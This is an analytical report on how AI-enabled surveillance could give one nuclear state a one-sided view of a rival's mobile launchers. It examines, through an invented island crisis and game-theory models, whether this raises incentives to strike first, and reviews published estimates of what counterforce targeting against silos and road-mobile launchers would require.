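# One-sided transparency and the incentive to strike first between AI-leading and AI-lagging states

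## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

One-sided transparency is a condition in which one state can observe another's military forces and plans much better than the other can observe it. Nuclear strategists have worried about vulnerable forces since the 1950s. Nuclear deterrence, or dissuading an attack by threatening retaliation, works only if some weapons would survive the attack, and hiding them is one of the main ways to ensure that. Artificial intelligence has renewed the worry because it could allow one nuclear-armed state to find missiles that its rival thought were safely hidden. A crisis between the two may then become more dangerous, even though neither wants a war. In this report, the leading state is the one with the better view, and the lagging state is the exposed one. In the AI case, the leading state is also the one ahead in AI.

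Suppose a lagging state keeps 60 nuclear missiles on trucks that move between forests, tunnels and sheds. For years, the leading state could find perhaps ten of them on a given day. Neither government wants a nuclear war, but they quarrel over an island, a collision at sea kills several sailors, and both put forces on alert. That same week, a new AI system in the leading state uses satellites, drones and intercepted radio traffic to locate 54 of the 60 launchers and track them as they move. Some generals warn the president that they may soon lose track of the launchers, because the lagging state will change its habits once it notices. Officials in the lagging state have seen drones turn up wherever the trucks go, but cannot tell how much the rival knows. Because a missile destroyed on the ground deters nobody, one of them proposes firing a few before the rival can destroy them.

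### The chain of claims

Written out, the reasoning behind this story has five steps:

1. AI improves a state's ability to collect and analyse information about a rival.
2. The rival's forces and plans become visible to that state, while its own stay hidden.
3. With this view, the leading state could destroy so much of the lagging state's force that no effective retaliation would follow.
4. The lagging state's leaders believe this.
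5. Each side then has a reason to strike first.

How much a state can collect, and how much of a rival's force that reveals, are technical questions that depend on sensors, software and the rival's skill at hiding. Whether the leading state could disarm its rival is also mostly technical, but it requires more than finding the weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an attacker would have to track mobile launchers all over a large country at the same time, pass their positions to its strike forces and hit them before they drove off. Even with a nearly complete map, the answer also depends on a judgement about acceptable damage. The map in the story is missing six launchers, so whether the leading state "could disarm" its rival depends partly on how much damage its president would accept from six missiles.

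The lagging state's leaders can be wrong in either direction about whether their retaliatory forces are exposed. Horowitz locates the danger in a loss of national confidence in those forces, which can happen whether or not anyone can actually find them. A government that wrongly thinks its forces are exposed may act just like one whose forces are. If the leading state kept its new system perfectly secret, the system would frighten nobody, but the leading state would still be tempted to strike first. The temptation therefore depends on the leading state's confidence that it can locate the other state's forces, while the fear requires only that the lagging state suspect its forces can be found.

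The leading state's confidence may be misplaced. Horowitz expects overconfidence to do the most harm when a technology is new, because armed forces may think AI has given them a surveillance advantage and take more risks in a crisis. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, is less sure that leaders would trust AI that much. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asked whether a president would believe without doubt an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons.

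The last step depends on political will, since a state can have a reason to strike first and still not do it. *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, bases the decision on two variables: how certain leaders are that the enemy will attack if they hold back, and how much better off they expect to be if they attack than if they let the enemy attack at a time of its choosing. The second variable includes political consequences, which can be decisive. In October 1973 Israel saw considerable military advantage in hitting Egypt first, but held back because of the political damage it expected from attacking.

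### First strikes, second strikes and the reasons for them

The phrase "striking first" covers two acts that strategists and lawyers distinguish. A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to attack and it would rather strike first than second. The standard example, including in *Striking First*, is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A preventive attack is one that a state makes when it expects no enemy attack soon but would rather fight now than after its rival has become stronger. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one.

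Writers on AI often fail to distinguish preventive from preemptive attacks. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a state permanently behind in AI that might "preemptively hobble" the leader's AI capability. By the definitions above, that would be a preventive attack, because the lagging state would be acting on fear of how powerful the leader might become. The officials in the island crisis instead fear what the leader might do on Thursday.

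A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation by the side that was attacked. If the leading state fires at the 54 launchers on its map, that is a first strike, and any return fire from the other six is a second strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Britain, for instance, keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so an attacker that cannot find the submarine on patrol cannot escape retaliation. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* adds that the command systems that direct the response must survive as well as the weapons.

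Counterforce is the targeting of an enemy's weapons and their command systems, such as the trucks in the forest, instead of its cities or economy. A disarming strike is the extreme case, a counterforce first strike that leaves the victim with nothing to retaliate with. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes such a strike starting and ending a war between great powers within hours because the victim cannot retaliate. A disarming strike need not be nuclear. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, raises the possibility that sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons together could threaten mobile nuclear forces without any first use of nuclear weapons.

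Michael Gerson traces the idea to two books from 1946 in his chapter of Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, a collection from the US Army War College. Bernard Brodie saw atomic weapons chiefly as a threat to cities and trusted in the ability to retaliate. William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases", in which each side would attack the other's atomic forces and surprise could decide the outcome. One-sided transparency matters most in Borden's kind of war, because cities are easy to find without it.

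Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. If two states each keep submarines the other cannot find, neither can save itself by shooting first, however bitter their quarrel. James Acton, also writing in Colby and Gerson, prefers a narrower definition, in which a crisis is stable if fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither government a reason, real or perceived, to fire its own nuclear weapons first. Acton's wording usefully counts perceived incentives alongside real ones, but it leaves out the leading state's temptation to strike because it sees an opportunity. The argument about AI involves both fear and opportunity, so it needs the broader definition.

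Acton also warns against judging stability by weapons alone. A crisis can be stable only if the forces involved give no advantage to the side that shoots first, but this doesn't guarantee stability, because emotion, bad advice and poor communication also push leaders towards war.

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is a state's incentive to use its weapons early because it expects to lose them if it waits. The official who proposes firing a few missiles is responding to this pressure. Acton thinks a limited nuclear strike, meant to scare the opponent into backing down, is much more likely than an all-out attack. Only Russia comes close to being able to blunt American retaliation with a massive first strike. The conclusion that "each side has a reason to strike first" therefore covers two different reasons. The leading state would strike to disarm its rival. The lagging state cannot see its rival's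 forces well enough to do that, so it could only strike to punish or frighten, knowing that the rival would retaliate.

One-sided transparency can thus endanger the state that enjoys it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found this field, gives an example in the foreword to Colby and Gerson. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building retaliatory forces that could survive an attack. Some senators asked why he did not prefer Soviet weapons that the United States could destroy. McNamara answered that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to attack.

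### Locations, intentions and command systems

A state can be transparent in different respects, but most of the debate concerns where its weapons are. Knowing this increases the advantage of striking first. For mobile weapons, the knowledge is soon out of date, since a truck's position is of little use an hour after the truck has left. Missile silos, which are reinforced shafts in fixed places, are little affected by this kind of transparency because they rely on concrete more than on concealment. How well AI can find particular weapons is a large, separate question.

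Leaders' intentions are harder to see, and *Striking First* stresses that observers can deduce only so much about them from visible objects and actions. Trucks might leave their garages to prepare to fire, as a bluff, or to take cover, and an intelligence service usually needs an informant or an intercepted message to tell which. Knowing intentions affects the other variable in the RAND study, the certainty of the threat, and can favor peace. A leading state that could follow the lagging state's cabinet discussions, and heard no talk of attack, would lose its best ground for preemption. If it heard an order to launch, it would have the near-certainty that preemption requires and that governments very rarely have. The claim that "AI makes the rival's forces and plans visible" therefore combines two discoveries that may have opposite effects on a president's willingness to strike first.

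Transparency can also expose a state's nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which its leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. A rival that knows who can authorise a launch and which links carry the order may be able to prevent retaliation without finding every missile. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani lists disabling these networks as one of three ways to undermine a second-strike capability, along with destroying the whole arsenal and building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. The lagging state therefore has reason to fear that its six hidden launchers could survive an attack but never receive a launch order.

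### Why AI might open the gap

AI might give one side such knowledge first for several reasons. The most obvious is that satellites, drones and undersea sensors produce far more data than human analysts can examine in time. Horowitz describes how algorithms could process and combine these streams quickly enough to follow mobile launchers in close to real time. Combining sources matters as much as speed, because a blurred radar image, a burst of radio traffic and a fuel delivery may mean little separately but a good deal together. Pruet and colleagues list how well AI can draw usable conclusions from many sources, under time pressure and despite deception, among the main uncertainties for international security.

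They give more space to a stranger possibility, that AI could infer protected information from unprotected information. One of their two classes of secrets, social secrets, covers facts about the human world, such as a cabinet's deliberations on war plans. These stay secret partly because human behaviour is hard to predict. As prediction improves, an AI system might approximate what ministers said in private without a spy or a leak. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom the OpenAI team interviewed, saw a related danger in patterns in how armed forces operate.

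Technological secrets concern the physical world, and anyone clever enough can discover them independently. British government cryptographers invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others discovered and published it. A capable AI system might likewise work out the physics of a rival's weapons without stolen blueprints. It might also help break codes, and a state that has stored its rival's encrypted messages could then read years of them at once.

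Any of this could happen to both sides equally. The case for a one-sided gap rests on where the work takes place. Pruet and colleagues observe that advances made inside a small data centre may uncover what an adversary wants to protect, yet be essentially impossible for that adversary to see from outside. A better method of analysing satellite photographs, for example, would not be visible from space as a new bomber fleet would. The point is stronger for analysing intelligence than for collecting it, because drones and satellites are visible, and the officials in the invented crisis grew suspicious because they saw the drones. The claim that the gap will be one-sided is also a conjecture. The OpenAI paper draws on interviews with senior officials and on existing research, and it presents the fate of secrecy as an open question. Horowitz judges that armed forces are too early in adopting AI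 for anyone to assess its effect on nuclear stability empirically.

Better awareness may reduce the risk of war as well as raise it. Pruet and colleagues note that weak awareness can feed fears of attack and so invite preemption, which is one reason arms control came to include transparency measures. Seeing more can calm those fears, but it can also encourage adventurism by persuading leaders that they would win. Under mutual transparency, where each side can observe the other on similar terms (as the Open Skies agreement on observation flights intended), both governments are exposed to both effects. One-sided transparency divides the effects unevenly. The leading state may learn from its map that its rival's trucks are only running for cover, and relax, or it may notice that nearly all of them are within reach. The lagging state has no such map and cannot check whether the leading state's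 bombers are loading.

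## How fear of being attacked can make attack rational

In the island crisis, the lagging state has to guess whether an attack is coming, and the leading state knows that a frightened rival may fire first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether guessing about each other's guesses in this way could drive two rational sides into a war that neither wants. The version in his *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he expects to be shot, and the householder, who can see this, has a reason to shoot even sooner. It seems that a temptation too slight to cause an attack by itself could grow on each side with every round of "he thinks I think" until somebody fires.

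Schelling found that between two fully rational players, fear of attack does not grow as each considers the other's fear. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a surprise attack on a waiting opponent 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5, so neither has a good reason to attack first. Each also has some chance of attacking anyway, through error, madness or a taste for war that the payoffs leave out, and both players know both chances. With these payoffs, a player does better to wait as long as the other's chance of attacking for no good reason is below 50%. If both chances are 20%, both players wait. Worrying about the other's worry does not change this, because both know that a 20% risk is not enough to make either attack. If one chance rises above 50%, the player facing it attacks, the other foresees this and attacks too, and war is certain.

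Two states' fears of attack therefore increase each other only if another factor is present, such as ignorance of the other side's motives, leaders prone to panic or unreliable warning. Even without such a factor, a state that prefers peace will attack if the risk of being attacked is high enough, and one-sided transparency can change that threshold.

### The threshold for striking first

Schelling's rule compares the harm from attacking when no attack was coming with the harm from waiting when one was. In a simplified version, harm to the lagging state is measured relative to a crisis that ends peacefully, which counts as 0. Striking first causes harm A, whatever the rival had planned. Waiting causes no harm if no attack comes and harm B if one does. If the state's leaders put the chance of an attack at p, the expected harm from waiting is pB, so striking first does less harm when p is larger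 than A/B.

Suppose that the lagging state's launchers are well hidden. If it strikes first, its loss is 60, because the leading state would retaliate. If it waits and is attacked, its loss is only slightly higher, at 65, because most of its launchers would survive. Striking first is therefore rational only if its leaders put the chance of an attack above 60/65, or about 92%. Then the leading state locates 54 of the 60 launchers. An attack could now destroy almost the whole force, so the loss from waiting and being attacked rises to 100 and the threshold falls to 60%. Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 70% would have waited before, but now they have reason to strike first, even though the leading state's intentions have not changed.

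Now suppose the leading state can also see an attack in preparation. It notices crews getting ready, or intercepts the order, and destroys many of the missiles before they launch. Firing first would then achieve little and bring retaliation at least as bad as before. A rises to 90, and the threshold goes back up to 90%.

| What the leading state can see | Cost of striking first (A) | Cost of an attack while waiting (B) | Lagging state strikes if it puts the chance of attack above |
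|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60 | 65 | 92% |
| Launcher locations | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Locations and preparations to fire | 90 | 100 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of each change does not depend on them. Exposed locations make waiting more dangerous and so favour an early strike, while exposed plans make an early strike less useful and so favour waiting.

The lagging state's leaders will go on acting as if A were 60 unless they know that the rival can see their preparations. Exposure can also change p, not just the threshold. Leaders who learn that the rival has found their launchers may think it is now more likely to attack. If they then start preparing to fire where the rival can watch, an attack probably does become more likely.

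The leading state has a threshold too, and a better view can lower it to its own cost. Take Schelling's payoffs again and suppose that one player faces a 60% chance of an attack for no good reason. Striking first is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 minus 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1. So the player strikes, the opponent foresees this and strikes as well, and both get 0. Had the first player been unable to achieve surprise, striking would have been worth 0, it would have waited, and both would have done better. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should visibly blunt its own capacity for surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. The comparison is with two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault: if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. (Similar reasoning lay behind Schelling's interest in letting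 rivals inspect each other.)

### How fear spreads when motives are hidden

Governments do not know each other's chances of attacking as precisely as Schelling's players do. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) assumes that each government knows what it would lose by attacking, politically as well as militarily, but not what its rival would lose. Under this assumption fear does spread, and a small example shows how.

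Suppose attacking a peaceful rival brings a gain of 10, staying peaceful under attack brings a loss of 60, and the cost of attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Governments with costs below 10, which make up 20% of the possibilities, attack whatever the rival does. A government with a cost of 15 would stay peaceful if it knew its rival would too, but it cannot rule out that it faces one of the 20%. It can expect to lose 7 if it attacks and 12 if it waits, so it attacks, as does every government with a cost below 20. Now 40% of possible rivals are dangerous, which leads governments with costs up to 30 to attack as well. This continues until every government attacks, so war is certain even though 80% of governments would have kept the peace with a peaceful rival.

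The process stops early if some governments would never attack, even if they were sure of being attacked. With costs that range up to 100, one government in ten attacks out of greed, another one in ten out of fear, and the rest stay peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström treat the two sides as alike, but their equations also work for unequal ones. If costs still range from 0 to 100 and exposure raises only the lagging state's loss from waiting, from 60 to 90, that state's chance of attacking rises from 20% to 30%. The leading state's chance also rises, from 20% to 25%, because it now faces a state more likely to attack. The leading state's own forces are as safe as before, and its temptation is no greater.

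Uncertainty can also deter governments from attacking. If the gain from attacking a passive rival is larger than the loss from staying passive when attacked, the situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The best reply to a likely attack is then to back down. Baliga (2023), in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, calls this "deterrence by fear". Governments with only a weak wish to attack give up once they see even a small chance of meeting a determined opponent. Their caution encourages bolder governments to attack.

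In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) model disputes over territory and find that fear breeds aggression if conflict would do little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise fear restrains, especially if conflict would be very harmful. In this model, however, a government that faces a challenge can always avoid war by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström add in a footnote that if the players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, the prospect of great harm together with a large first-mover advantage could make fear breed aggression again. A lagging state that expects a disarming strike is in this position, so the destructiveness of nuclear war gives less reason to expect restraint in its case than in most others.

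### When no bargain will hold

Two states in a crisis can also negotiate, and because war is so wasteful, some division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks whether either side would keep to such a division. He compares the states to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The threat of later punishment, which usually deters cheating, does not help because the victim may not survive to carry it out.

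Fearon's condition for a stable peace is that the first-strike advantage is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. The advantage is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if it is attacked first. The costs are measured as shares of the value of what is in dispute.

Suppose the island is worth 100 points and war costs each side 15. Before it has its new AI system, the leading state has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 50% chance if the lagging state does. The leading state will not accept less than 45 points (60 minus 15), and the lagging state will not let it have more than 65 (50 plus 15), so any division between those limits can last. The 10-point advantage of striking first is well below the combined war costs of 30. Then the leading state finds the launchers, and its chance of winning with a first strike rises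 to 85%. It now wants at least 70 points, but the lagging state will still concede no more than 65. Both states would prefer a split of 67 to 33 over a war that they started at the same moment, but each would do better still by launching a surprise attack, so neither can trust the agreement.

These costs are far too low for a nuclear war. The gap between two chances of winning cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so the condition always holds once the combined costs are larger than the value of the stake. For a government that would not trade one of its cities for ten such islands, the costs of a nuclear war would be well above that level. A disarming strike could spare the leading state most of its own costs, but the lagging state would still face ruin if it started a war, so some bargain would remain possible, though probably a humiliating one. On this reasoning, exposure is more likely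 to lead to concessions than to war. The calculation changes if the lagging state's leaders believe their survival is at stake, because the costs of war are then smaller relative to what they would lose by giving in.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ever been large enough to rule out every bargain. Even the leaders of July 1914, who held extreme views about the value of attacking first, did not conclude that bargaining was impossible. First-strike advantages more plausibly make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would accept. In 1914, a few threatening signals, such as mobilisations, were enough to commit both sides to war. Not every military advantage for the attacker has this effect. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care mainly about survival may find war less attractive.

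Powell (2006) traces preemptive and preventive war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that leaves the state gaining power with little reason to keep its earlier promises. The shift takes minutes when it comes from a surprise attack, as in preemptive war, and years when it comes from a rival's rise, as in preventive war. If AI let the leading state locate the lagging state's launchers within a week, the lagging state could face both kinds of shift at once.

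### Temptation and fear between unequal states

The calculations so far have combined greed and fear. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, separate them. A state's predatory motive is what it would gain by attacking a rival that was sure to stay peaceful. Its preemptive motive is what it would gain by attacking rather than waiting if the rival was sure to attack.

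In their model, two sides repeatedly choose, at the same time, whether to attack, and peace lasts until one of them does. If both know exactly what peace is worth, whether peace is possible depends only on the predatory motive, because two sides that would not profit from a surprise attack can count on each other to refrain. If each side instead has its own very accurate but slightly imperfect estimate of what peace is worth, neither can be quite sure that the other reads the situation as it does. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call this strategic risk, and it makes the preemptive motive matter too, however small the errors are.

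Peace survives if the product of the two sides' margins is larger than the product of their preemptive gains. A side's margin is how much more it values lasting peace than a successful surprise attack, and its preemptive gain is how much more it values simultaneous war than being surprised. Suppose each side values lasting peace at 100, a surprise attack at 80, simultaneous war at 40 and being surprised at 10. Each margin is then 20 and each preemptive gain is 30, so the products are 400 and 900. Peace fails, even though neither side would profit from attacking a peaceful rival.

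When both sides have complete information, unequal strength always makes peace harder because it increases the stronger side's temptation to attack. Under strategic risk, it can make peace easier. An overwhelmingly strong state has little to fear from being hit first, and its weak rival has little to gain from hitting first, because the outcome would be much the same either way. Suppose the stronger side's margin falls to 10 and the weaker side's rises to 40, while the preemptive gains shrink to 5 each. The product of the margins is now 400 and the product of the gains is 25, so peace holds between unequal sides where it failed between equal ones. Chassang and Padro i Miquel add that, for this to work, the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make an attack on it unprofitable. If a surprise attack were worth 105 to the stronger side, it would attack even if it were certain that the weaker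 side would not.

In this model, inequality in the number of weapons is stabilising because it makes the timing of an attack matter less. A large lead in AI need not be stabilising, because one-sided transparency makes timing matter more. A lagging state with 60 exposed launchers loses most of them by waiting, so its preemptive gain rises, as does the leading state's payoff from surprise. The same objection applies to the model's result that very destructive weapons deter better than moderately destructive ones. That result assumes that it hardly matters who shoots first when arsenals are huge, which is true only if the arsenals can survive a first strike. The calming effect of inequality should therefore be strongest where the leading state is superior in everything, and weakest where its lead is mainly in its ability to see the other side's forces.

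### What the other side has seen

A government may also be unsure what its rival has observed. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) defines mistrust as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, misperception as imperfect observation of its actions, and misunderstanding as uncertainty about what the adversary has itself perceived or how far it trusts the other side. One of its examples is Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo but China saw as a significant escalation.

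Suppose that in the island crisis the lagging state moves its trucks out of their garages to take cover. The leading state's AI system classifies the movement as preparation to fire, and the leading state puts its bombers on alert. Officials in the lagging state do not know that the movement was misread, so the alert looks unprovoked to them, and they conclude that the rival is more hostile than they had thought. Both sides have now drawn a false conclusion, and neither can correct the other's because neither knows what the other saw.

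Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when two sides meet repeatedly, private errors of this kind can lead to long periods of conflict from a single mistake, permanent conflict, or cycles of conflict and peace. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had earlier studied a single encounter and suggested that wars between two sides that both want only security would be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improved. When encounters repeat, such conflicts can remain quite likely even as the chance of misperception shrinks towards zero. A more accurate AI system would make the leading state less likely to misread the trucks, but it would not necessarily solve the problem, because the lagging state would still not know how its rival had read them.

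### Taking turns, talking and disagreeing at home

Most of these models have both sides choose at the same time. The published version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's chapter, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), compares this with a game in which one side moves first and the other observes and responds. Suppose peace is worth 1, mutual conflict 0, attacking a peaceful rival 0.5 and being attacked while peaceful −1. If both sides choose simultaneously, peace is possible only when each puts the chance that the other is a born aggressor at one third or less. If they take turns, and a peaceful move has a 5% chance of looking aggressive, the first mover can rationally begin peacefully even if it puts that chance as high as 47%, because it gains nothing from an attack that the rival will see and answer. With a 30% chance of misreading, the limit falls to 29%, so taking turns makes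 peace harder to sustain than choosing simultaneously. This is encouraging for alerts and mobilisations, which a rival can match, but less so for a disarming strike, which is meant to leave the rival unable to respond.

Communication might remove the problem altogether. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two governments that want peace, and would attack only out of fear, could not resolve the matter by talking. Baliga and Sjöström find that even messages that commit neither side to anything can almost eliminate the problem, provided that true aggressors are rare. In their model, aggressors and the most peaceful governments send conciliatory messages, while moderately tough governments send threatening ones because they most want to learn what the other side will do so that they can match it. Two threatening messages lead to peace because they show that neither side is an aggressor. And since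 moderately tough governments don't send conciliatory messages, fear can't spread step by step among the governments that do.

One-sided transparency makes frank talk harder, as Japan's war with Russia in 1904 illustrates. According to Fearon, Japan's far superior intelligence service had given it a clear view of Russia's strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia, while the Russians knew little about the quality of Japan's reformed army. They were confident that Japan would not dare attack, so they refused to make real concessions in the talks of 1903. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately, and Japan attacked. In this case the exposed state's complacency, rather than its fear, helped to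 bring on the war.

Partial knowledge of a rival's resolve can also be dangerous. Balsgaard's *Arms Races and War* (2016) includes a bargaining model, written with Thomas Jensen, in which one state makes a demand after receiving an imperfect signal of how willing the other is to fight. Complete information brings peace, but improving a signal that remains imperfect sometimes makes war more likely. For example, a state with no idea of its rival's resolve might make a modest demand that any rival would accept, while a state with a fairly good idea might demand more and occasionally cause a war by misjudging its rival.

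The most important assumption is probably that each state is a single rational actor. Schelling produced the spiral by dropping this assumption. If the householder and the burglar shoot from nerves rather than calculation, each one's nervousness makes the other more nervous. A cabinet can behave similarly even if all its members are rational. They have different thresholds for striking first, so more of them favour it as an attack seems more likely, and the decision may depend on which members are present.

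Fear of surprise can also make a perfectly rational government more likely to attack when its warning system is imperfect. Any warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes an attack by mistake more likely. Its rival, now in greater danger, does the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because it concerns how long people will hold back in an emergency. A leading state could photograph every launcher its rival owns without learning how long the rival's officers would wait.

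## What a leading state needs in order to disarm a rival

The calculations for the island crisis assumed that a state could destroy the 54 launchers it had found. In practice, the attacker would also have to tell real weapons from lookalikes, confirm each hit, block the order to retaliate and shoot down whatever its rival still fired. Russia and China have silos and submarines as well as trucks, and an attacker would have to strike all of them within minutes.

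The difficulty of disarming a rival depends a good deal on timing. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise attack in peacetime the easiest case, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. Only the handful of submarines at sea would be hard to locate. In a crisis the launchers scatter, but Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, points out that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and thinks that doing so could provoke the attack it was meant to survive. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also warn that satellites unable to follow a launcher on the road may still show its crew preparing to move, which gives the leading state a reason to strike before the launcher leaves.

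### Silos

An attacker knows where a rival's silos are but must hit them hard enough to destroy them. The best-known argument that this has become easy is "The New Era of Counterforce", a 2017 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which they summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors are making weapons easier to find, and arms reductions have left fewer weapons to destroy. By their estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Reaching 90% with the 1985 warheads would have taken about 25 per silo.

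Lieber and Press think a plausible strike could now eliminate 200 silos. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo and misses are independent, one warhead per silo would leave 20 standing on average, two would leave two, and three would usually leave none. The gain in accuracy came from better guidance and from submarines that know their own position more precisely, with little contribution from AI. Greater accuracy also permits smaller warheads, and in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* Lieber and Press describe nuclear strikes that would produce virtually no fallout.

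A state under attack can still launch its silo-based missiles before the warheads land. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that to launch all of them in time, an American president would have to decide at least nine minutes before impact. Pimpale suggests that the attacker fire submarine missiles on low trajectories, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, less time than leaders would need to assess the warning and respond. Fetter and Sankaran find that a ballistic missile on a low trajectory arrives two to four minutes sooner than a hypersonic glider, a weapon many officials fear for its speed.

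### Launchers on the road

A missile truck is easy to destroy, but the attacker has to know where it will be when the warhead lands. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather records for 2021 at four American submarine and bomber bases and found only 64 hours in the year when a satellite could have photographed all four at once.

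Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a fleet of 21 large radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion over 20 years. Even on optimistic assumptions, the fleet could have watched for moving vehicles in a given area only 40% to 67% of the time. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated several such fleets, modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and planned nuclear strikes to cover the area where it might be. In these simulations, tracking launchers well enough for such strikes took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

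Small satellites have changed these costs less than one might expect from their prices. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each searches ground about 100 times more slowly than a large satellite in the 2007 study, so matching the large satellite would take about 100 of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, roughly the same price. More of them would pass overhead, though, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

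AI probably helps most with recognising launchers in the images. In the 80,000 Hours interview he gave with Lalwani, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes launcher-hunting as a classic pattern-recognition problem. He notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them for use as training data. But even rare mistakes matter when ordinary vehicles vastly outnumber launchers. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a program which mistook one vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. At that ratio, the leading state in the island crisis would have about 6,000 ordinary vehicles on its target list along with the 60 launchers, unless other intelligence narrowed the search.

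A target-recognition program's estimate of its own accuracy may be unreliable. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since the trial became public in 2021, but a better program can still be overconfident in conditions that its training data did not cover.

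A long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to reach its target. A launcher truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres in open country. Doubling its speed quadruples the area, so driving faster is a useful countermeasure. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could choose between roads or leave them. At 36 warheads each, destroying the 60 launchers would take 2,160 warheads, more than the 1,550 that New START, the last US-Russian arms treaty, let either side deploy. An attacker would need far fewer if its missiles could receive new coordinates in flight. The United States has never given its nuclear missiles this ability, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even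 divert the warhead.

It is also difficult to confirm that a strike destroyed its target. Sensors on GPS satellites can locate a nuclear explosion, but an explosion in the right place does not prove that the truck was still there.

Published modelling mostly favours mobile missile launchers over the forces trying to find them. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) found that China could not count on its DF-31 missiles surviving an attack by the huge American arsenal. But fairly simple countermeasures could defeat persistent tracking by radar satellites, so neither government could be fully confident. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that other researchers had implicitly assumed that armies would operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect them today. Bracken thinks no single sensor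 will find mobile missiles, but expects rapid progress from AI that directs and combines many sources, including drone video, mobile phones, hacked computers and informers. MacDonald's later model partly addresses this argument by combining several remote sensors, but it does not cover an informer in the garrison.

### Submarines

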